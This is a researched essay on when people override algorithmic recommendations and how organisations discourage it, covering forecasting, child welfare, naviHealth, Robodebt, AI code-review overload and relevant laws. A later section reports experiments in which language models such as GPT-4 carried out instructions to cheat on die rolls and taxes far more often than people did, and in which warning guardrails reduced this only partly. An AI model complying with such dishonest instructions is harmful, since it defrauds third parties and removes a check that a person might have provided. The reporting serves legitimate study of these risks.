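Profit is closer to what a company wants than misconduct is to what a court wants, or length of stay to what an employer wants. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) measured profit at a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants who could override the company's decision software reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They raised profits on products with growing sales but lowered them on mature and declining ones. This would make sense if software does best with a long sales history and people can improve on it when the history is short.

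A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied merchants at a spare parts chain who could change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Allowing these changes raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the software. The results may differ because these merchants corrected an input and the algorithm still did the calculation, whereas merchants in the first experiment overrode the software's decisions. Neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly.

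The highest-margin tenth of the 17,476 products accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit, and merchants slightly reduced profits on some low-margin products. Yet they changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, regardless of margin.

Kesavan and colleagues also show why a well-informed person can still make a forecast worse. Let *e* be the algorithm's error and *a* the merchant's adjustment. After the adjustment, the variance of the error is

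var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2 cov(*e*, *a*).

The second term is the noise that adjusting adds, which is positive whenever adjustments vary. The third is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjusting reduces the variance only if the third term is negative and larger in size than the second. In the experiment, var(*a*) was about 2,361 and cov(*e*, *a*) about −2,065, so the variance fell by nearly 1,770. If the covariance had been half as large, the variance would have risen by about 300, even though merchants would still have moved forecasts in the right direction on average.

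In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually helped. Optimism about sales might explain some of this.

### Work that the software didn't count

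In the studies described so far, people and software mostly had the same goal, but supermarket managers sometimes had a different one. Van Donselaar and colleagues, in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), examined orders for 19,417 product-store combinations in five stores of one chain. Software proposed what to order and when, to minimise costs. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

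Moving an order forward means that goods sit in the shop for longer, which raises the cost of holding stock. But someone also has to unpack the goods and put them on shelves, and the software's objective left that work out. The researchers concluded that managers were accounting for this work and for the extra sales from keeping shelves full.

The researchers based this conclusion on the changes managers made, not on what managers said about themselves. The changes followed product characteristics such as shelf space and case size relative to average demand. Managers who were merely stubborn or careless would have had no reason to produce that pattern. The researchers then built a method that learned from the changes, and it spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar stock levels. So the managers were right about the missing cost, and software that accounted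 for it did better than they did.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When someone phones the county's hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score mainly reflects the chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. Call screeners and their supervisors then decide whether to open an investigation.

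*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies what happened when a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The researchers could work out what each score should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is good evidence that staff can catch errors, because nobody planned the fault and the staff were doing their ordinary jobs. But the researchers compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool would have shown if it had worked properly. They showed that staff could notice when the software miscalculated its target, which is different from noticing that foster-care placement is the wrong target.

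*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares four years of staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone. It uses a measure that doesn't come from the tool, the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. That gap would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm alone, and staff reduced it to 9 per cent. In interviews, staff said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

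A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, since staff could also narrow it by investigating the wrong families. The study's results on accuracy were less clear. Overrides also don't always reduce racial disparities. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research on Kentucky's bail tool, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the gap in releases.

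In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues used interviews and workplace observation to examine why Allegheny's staff disagreed with the tool. Staff had information that was not in the county's records, and they felt pressure from the organisation about how they used the score. They also saw that the tool's goal didn't match their own, because it predicts what may happen over two years, while they were trying to judge whether a child was in danger now.

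Suppose a family has a long history with the county and a score of 18, and a school calls because the child has missed a week of classes. The screener finds no immediate danger and doesn't open an investigation. If the county places the child in foster care 20 months later, an evaluator using the tool's target will mark the screener's decision as an error, even though she may have been right about the danger that week. The evaluator can also mistake a careless decision not to investigate for a safe one, because a child whose case nobody investigates is less likely to end up in foster care.

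### When a sound refusal looks like an error

Economists call this problem omitted payoff bias. An evaluator who measures only some of the things a decision-maker legitimately cares about can mistake the pursuit of the others for bad judgement. The term comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people. Judges might have accepted more of this crime to pursue another aim, such as racial fairness. But the study found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime examined, including violent crime, while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. That makes racial fairness an unlikely explanation for the judges' results, though no such check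 can cover every aim a judge might have.

The care management programme shows how large the bias could be when the target is wrong. Suppose doctors override the cost-based ranking 100 times, each time giving a place to a lower-scoring patient instead of a higher-scoring one. A year later, the hospital checks for each pair whether the chosen patient cost more than the one who missed out. Outside researchers also find out which of the two was sicker, which is what the hospital really wanted to know.

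| | Chosen patient was sicker | Chosen patient was not sicker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen patient cost more | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Chosen patient did not cost more | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The doctors were right in 40 of 100 overrides when judged by cost and 65 when judged by illness. A manager who saw only the cost figures might reasonably conclude that the doctors did worse than chance. The hospital has recorded 35 sound refusals as errors and 10 unsound ones as successes. If it bans overrides because of the cost figures, it will expect 20 more correct decisions per 100 but get 30 fewer.

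Cost is of some use as a check in this example. The doctor was right in 30 of the 40 cases (75 per cent) where the chosen patient cost more, and in 35 of the 60 (58 per cent) where the patient did not. A low cost is therefore a reason to be somewhat less confident in an override, but most of the overrides the hospital marks as errors were correct.

Collecting more data of the same kind won't fix this. With 10,000 overrides, the hospital would get a precise estimate that its doctors are right 40 per cent of the time. It might then train them to choose patients who will cost more, which is the same error the software makes.

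### When an unmeasured goal is an excuse

The doctors in this example could defend all 60 overrides marked as errors by saying that they were considering need rather than cost. They would be right about 35 and wrong about 25. Anyone who overrides a recommendation can make a similar defence. A hiring manager who picks his friends can say that he values team spirit, and a judge who is harsher on Black defendants can say that she has a feel for character. If no result could count against an override, the institution cannot find out who is good at overriding recommendations.

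The most direct test is to measure the goal the person claims to have had. For the doctors, that could mean laboratory results, as in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. For child welfare, it could mean injuries recorded by hospitals, since those records don't depend on whether the county decides to investigate. *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022), a randomised trial in a Colorado county, found fewer hospital visits for injuries among children whose screening teams could see a risk score. The trial compared teams with and without a score, so it supports using the tool alongside people but doesn't show which of their overrides were sound.

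Measuring another goal can also show whether people are trading one goal for another. Angelova and colleagues found that the bail judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on racial fairness as well, which is the opposite of what we would expect if judges with high misconduct rates were sacrificing accuracy for fairness. The researchers also weighted misconduct by its cost to society, in case some judges cared mainly about serious crime, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

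Even a goal that is hard to measure should leave a pattern in the overrides. The supermarket managers changed orders most for products whose characteristics suggested that a change would save handling work. If a doctor says that she overrides the ranking for patients who can't get to the clinic, those patients should live further away or miss more appointments than the others, and she should treat similar patients alike. A reason that she writes down before anyone knows the outcome is better evidence than one she gives afterwards. The bail judges who jailed low-risk defendants after someone else's violent offence fail this test. They could learn almost nothing from that offence about the person in front of them, and it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that reacting to it would have served.

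None of this works well for one person with a short record. Suppose a doctor's overrides are right 65 per cent of the time. After 100 overrides, the margin of error on her success rate is about 9 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish her from a coin toss. After 20, it is about 21 points, so her record could easily be due to chance. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge and still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A manager who reviews a nurse's last dozen overrides will learn something about those patients but very little about whether the nurse should have less discretion.

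The cases being compared also have to be similar. People tend to override recommendations in unusual cases, which may turn out badly whatever anyone decides. If patients whose doctors overrode the software die more often than other patients, the doctors may have overridden it for the sickest. Randomly assigning cases to decision-makers helps, as it did in the bail study. Where both options are acceptable, an institution could also randomise whether it follows the person's decision or the software's, but it couldn't ethically do this when a screener believes a child is in danger.

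Evidence that someone was pursuing another goal doesn't show whether they were entitled to pursue it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge there who released a risky defendant because his children needed him would have exceeded her authority, even if she was right about the children. But Virginia's sentencing judges had the authority to be lenient with young offenders. Angelova and colleagues point out that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where the algorithm often predicts only part of what the judge is allowed to consider.

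## How do organisations weaken the ability to refuse?

A caseworker's good judgement only helps her clients if her employer lets her act on it. Few organisations forbid staff outright to refuse a recommendation. More often, managers set targets that penalise refusing, leave objections unanswered, send people more work than they can check, or give the work to software that is less likely to object. They may do this for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, without intending to silence anyone.

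### Targets tied to a prediction

After a serious illness or operation, many older Americans spend some weeks in a nursing home before going home. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, decide how long they will pay for this care. The company naviHealth manages it for several insurers, including its sister company UnitedHealthcare. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how many days the patient will stay.

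Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Their articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. American nurses have complained of similar pressure to follow software, but the STAT reporters also saw naviHealth's written targets.

How long a patient is likely to stay can differ from how long the patient needs to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, first author of the study of the cost model, told STAT that length of stay also depends on family support, how accessible the patient's home is and what the patient can afford. A patient may therefore get a short estimate partly because similar earlier patients ran out of money.

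Case managers ran the software, collected the medical records and recommended whether payment should continue. One of naviHealth's doctors then made the final decision. According to the internal documents, case managers in 2022 had a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, which the company narrowed to less than 1 per cent for 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so under the 2023 target, ten patients allotted 100 days in total were meant to stay less than 101 days between them.

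Suppose a case manager has 30 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, or 510 days in all. A limit of 1 per cent over the prediction allows her about 5 extra days in total. If one patient gets an infection and needs another week, the manager exceeds the limit unless another patient leaves early. She could also exceed it by chance. If the predictions were right on average, but the days patients needed varied around them with a standard deviation of 8 days, she would go over the limit about 45 per cent of the time even if she approved no unnecessary days.

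Over 100,000 patients, the same variation would nearly cancel out, and 1 per cent would be a generous margin. The target can therefore make sense for a whole company even if one employee's chances of meeting it depend mostly on luck. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, but it also appeared in a document setting out one case manager's goals for the year, and a presentation to staff tracked results against it month by month.

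The 2023 target also counted "short stays", which occur when patients choose to recover at home or soon have to go back to hospital. A patient who suddenly got worse could therefore have helped a case manager meet the target.

Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She said she fell behind because of her caseload. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and up to 40 in one week, said it was impossible to handle them all properly. Families sometimes screamed at Lynch when payment was about to stop, although a doctor had made the decision. This put her in something close to a moral crumple zone.

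In 2021, employees in at least two states complained anyway, writing in internal messages that the company's doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed IV antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

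UnitedHealth says that naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees an incentive to do so. It says that medical directors base their decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria, and that length of stay is one of several measures of a case manager's work. A spokesperson says that if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons.

The company doesn't dispute that the target existed, and a target can discourage refusals even if it is one of several measures. Having to explain extra days to a supervisor is a personal burden on those who refuse, like the penalty the caseworker Ines faced for each override. Several former employees considered the software useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to managers who treated its estimate as a date to meet. When managers do this, a reasonable prediction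 can become a misspecified objective without anyone changing the software.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" to their complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Even if correct, these figures don't give an error rate for all denials, because the few patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest.

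Hilton (2025) reported in *Minnesota judge* that a breach of contract claim could go ahead. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the surviving claims rest on UnitedHealthcare's coverage terms, under which clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court therefore has to consider who made the decisions, a narrower question than whether the predicted length of stay was a good target. Those terms would be hard to apply to a doctor who signs whatever the software proposes.

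The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software, including documents on whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) lists employee incentives among two categories of documents that the judge refused. Documents about incentives would be the best evidence on whether staff could safely disagree. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that she granted at least part of six categories out of seven, so one of the two reports must be wrong.

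In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked the court to let it change its formal answer to the lawsuit, which the plaintiffs oppose in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The dispute is over the filed-rate defence, a rule that generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence supporting a class action was a month away, and the allegations about the software were still unproven.

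### Objections that change nothing

NaviHealth's staff could at least argue about individual patients. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials, lawyers and a tribunal member challenged the method itself, but the government kept using it for years.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared benefit records with tax records to find people it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a full year. If the records didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips to explain why, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from that average.

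Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and lives on benefits for the next six months, earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
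|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the average implies | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$600 |
| Benefit she was due | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | none | A$150 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and ask for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Her annual income is correct, so checking it against the tax records again would not reveal the mistake. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped.

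Staff had sometimes used averages before Robodebt, but they also investigated cases and could ask employers for details. Under the new scheme, the people who received letters had to find the payslips themselves, and these were sometimes years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he said that about A$751 million had been wrongly recovered from some 381,000 people.

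In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year nevertheless indicated that the scheme needed no new legislation.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, in early 2017 to explain what was going wrong. The scheme continued, and Taylor retired later that year. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on Australia's benefits tribunals for decades, ruled in several cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher body ruled on the point. The department kept raising debts in the same way against other people. The government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended that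 September, though this doesn't prove that his rulings were the reason.

In 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised against it and while it was losing a test case in the Federal Court.

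All of these people had grounds for doubt, and several had the expertise to settle the question, but their objections were ineffective. Each objection remained in a draft, an email or a ruling about one person. Correcting an individual debt could even protect the scheme, because it removed a complaint while the method stayed in place for everyone who hadn't complained.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people usually knew of the hazard but their organisations did not act on it. The causes they list include cultures of "no bad news", constant rush and short-term financial thinking. Managers deserve some allowance for hindsight, because an inquiry into a disaster will nearly always find a warning, and nobody holds inquiries into warnings that turned out to be mistaken. They deserve less in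 this case, because the government could have asked its Solicitor-General in 2015 whether averaging was lawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It also found that Campbell did nothing of substance when she learned of information that exposed the scheme's illegality. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred individuals to other bodies for possible action.

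Campbell resigned from a later post in the Defence Department that month, after the department suspended her without pay. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, among them Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. The commission could not penalise people who had left, but those still employed received penalties such as fines and demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, but it reversed that decision in February 2025 and opened an investigation.

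These consequences came at least six years after the objections. A colleague of Taylor's deciding in 2017 whether to speak up would have seen one objector retire, another lose his seat on the tribunal, and the scheme continue.

### More work than people can check

An organisation can also weaken refusal without discouraging anyone, by producing more recommendations than its staff have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through such a change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which another engineer normally reviews before it merges into the shared version. This review is the main opportunity to refuse the change.

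The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer rose from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to about 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled some 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

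| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to roughly 210, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. This would be expected if people had a fixed amount of attention and gave the extra work whatever was left.

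It is harder to show that this did any damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers had been letting bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these short-term measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

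They also describe the share of pull requests that merged as essentially flat, although a footnote shows that it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share that never merged therefore rose from 9 to 15 per cent. If reviewers had simply stopped refusing, that share should have fallen. But developers also abandon their own pull requests, so the figure can't show how often reviewers turned one down.

The company would learn even less from these measures about whether its objective was wrong. If an engineer adds a feature that customers don't need and the code works, nobody has to reverse it or fix it, and it counts towards the target. A reviewer with time to think might ask why the company was building it. The company asked for more pull requests and got them, mostly for new features and bug fixes, but He and colleagues point out that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

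One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses broader data, from public repositories of AI research software with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It reports that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the code showed signs of being written by AI. People were less likely to review pull requests with such signs, typically by about 8 percentage points. That gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

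AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, create a similar burden when they ask a person to approve each step. Suppose an engineer supervises five agents and each asks for permission every four minutes. She receives 75 requests an hour and has 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check at most 30 an hour, even if she does nothing else. She must either approve the other 45 without a proper check or leave the agents waiting, which would reduce the time savings her employer bought them for.

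According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), it is still an open question how many agents one person can supervise without tiring or missing too many errors. The paper compares this with the older question of how many employees one manager can oversee, which depends on the task. It proposes stricter control over irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider. The engineer could then use her 30 checks on those. This would not help if more than 30 requests an hour were irreversible, or if the harm came from many small steps that each looked safe.

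### Replacing people who might refuse

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, meaning the range of instructions that someone carries out without stopping to think about them. They argue that an AI agent's zone can be very wide, because it will follow any instruction that does not trip a safety filter. An organisation that gives an employee's work to such an agent may lose a person who would have refused.

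Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Most used a die-roll task in which each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number, for ten rolls. Participants earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six earned six cents whatever the die showed.

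In the first experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine do it. One group gave the machine a rule for every number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Another group chose whether the machine would learn from honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest example data. A third group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
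|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results among those who delegated. The percentages are hard to compare exactly because the researchers had to define honesty differently for each method, but the pattern held when they compared the reported numbers instead. They attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" requires a person to state the lie explicitly, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the details to the machine.

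Executives can be in a similar position. An executive who sets a target for length of stay never has to tell anyone to stop paying for a particular patient on a drip. This comparison goes beyond what the experiment tested, though. Köbis and colleagues also expected more people to delegate when the method was vague, but about half delegated whichever method they had, which weakens any suggestion that people seek out ways to avoid giving an explicit instruction.

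*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also compared how often people and machines follow instructions to cheat. In one task, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting their die rolls, once for a human agent and once for a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for cheating to the maximum, 42 per cent of the people complied, compared with 93 per cent for the language model GPT-4. In a second task, where agents declared income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4.

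Whether the agent was a machine or a person affected how many dishonest requests it carried out more than how much cheating people asked for. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines for noticeably more cheating than they asked of other people, and the difference in the tax task was small. In a separate experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

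The difference grows when an order needs several people's cooperation. If three employees each had a 42 per cent chance of going along with a dishonest order, and decided independently, all three would comply about 7 per cent of the time. Three software agents with a 93 per cent chance each would all comply about 80 per cent of the time. Real colleagues don't decide independently, since people comply more readily when they see others doing so. An employer can also replace those who refuse. Even so, a bad order is more likely to be stopped if many people are needed to carry it out.

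Köbis and colleagues tested guardrails, short messages warning the model against dishonesty, and found that they reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The messages were a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting. Each was placed either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The explicit ban at the end of the request worked best. It is also the least practical, because someone has to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and write a ban for it, and an organisation that stands to gain from the wrongdoing has little reason to do so.

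The models in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are several generations old, and current models may comply at different rates. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the guardrails, so newer models were not automatically better at refusing.

A die-roll task can show that the way people give instructions changes how honest they are, because the researchers assigned the methods at random and held everything else constant. Earlier research has also linked behaviour in the task to fare-dodging and dishonest selling. But the participants were strangers playing for cents. The human agents lost only a small bonus by refusing, and had no manager, mortgage or professional licence to consider. At naviHealth, by Lynch's account, someone could lose their job for refusing. We therefore can't use the 58 per cent who would not cheat fully for a stranger to estimate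 how many employees would refuse an employer.

The dishonest instructions were also easy to recognise. A person told to report a six whatever the die shows knows that this is a lie. A proposal of 8 hours of home care would give neither Ines nor a software agent doing her job any sign of dishonesty. Replacing her with software would remove a different safeguard, the chance that she visits the man and sees that he needs 20 hours.

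## What do laws require of human review, and do they protect people who disagree?

Much of what employers do to discourage refusals is legal. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to regulate how people review automated recommendations, but their rules serve different purposes.

Ines's software proposes 8 hours of home care for a man who needs about 20. A participation rule would require the county to include a person like her in the process. An override rule would require the county to let her enter 20. A protection rule would forbid her manager from ending her contract for doing so. The county could satisfy a participation rule by having her click "approve" thirty times a day. It could satisfy an override rule while ranking its caseworkers by how often they override the software.

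Of the adopted laws below, only the EU's directive on platform work expressly protects the reviewer. Two American bills would protect reviewers in health care. California's governor vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, and Congress has not passed the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025).

| Law or bill | Must a person take part? | Must that person be able to override? | Is that person protected for overriding? | Status in October 2026 |
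|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Yes, for serious decisions, with exceptions | Regulators read it that way | No | Has applied since 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Someone must oversee each high-risk system, though not each decision | Yes | No | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
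| AB 1979 (California) | Yes, in patient care | By implication | No | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | Yes, for discipline and dismissal | The employer can't use an output that the reviewer rejects | Not expressly | Signed; takes effect 1 July 2027 |
| AB 2575 (California) | No separate rule | Declared as state policy | Yes | Vetoed |
| Right to Override Act (US) | Yes, in health care | Yes | Yes | Introduced October 2025, not passed |

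### Decisions "based solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision.

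The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because a bank could pay someone to press a button. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines require more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this reading, Article 22 is partly an override rule, but it does not protect a reviewer whose manager resents the changes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even where a person could have taken the decision.

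In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a subtler way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant after seeing a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

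If that argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had a right only against the lender, even though only the agency could explain the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low enough score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges therefore considered how lenders used the score in practice, not just their formal freedom to ignore it.

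On that approach, the Polish job centres' profiles might well have counted as automated decisions, because staff accepted nearly all of them. Recommendations that people reject half the time, as Kentucky's judges did, probably would not. But the judgment sets no percentage, and an acceptance rate alone is an awkward test. A credit agency can also add a contract clause in which customers promise not to rely heavily on the score, but checking whether they keep that promise is harder.

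The SCHUFA judgment helps the applicant assert rights against the company that built the score. It gives no new protection to the loan officer if she thinks the score is wrong and her bank forbids exceptions.

### What the AI Act asks of developers and employers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to describing what a reviewer needs. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits, credit, policing and courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

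Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Together, the two articles cover authority and grounds for doubt fairly well. "Support" could include enough time to check a case, but the act doesn't specify how much, so a manager who assigns thirty files a day may consider a training video sufficient support.

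Neither article protects a reviewer from penalties for overriding. The act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act, so a caseworker could safely report that her office had given her no power to override. If she had that power and lost her contract for using it, she would first have to persuade someone that punishing her was a breach. She could argue that the power means little if using it can end her contract, but a plain ban on retaliation would protect her much more directly.

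An override rule could still change existing practice. Spanish police can raise the risk level that VioGén computes for a woman but cannot lower it, which fits poorly with a power to override or reverse an output. Spain could reply that the act requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and that underestimating the danger can lead to a death. The act also may not apply to VioGén, because it excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people, and VioGén adds up weighted answers.

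These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days beforehand, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Protection for reviewers at delivery and taxi apps

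The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions. These people must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including authority to override a decision. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job.

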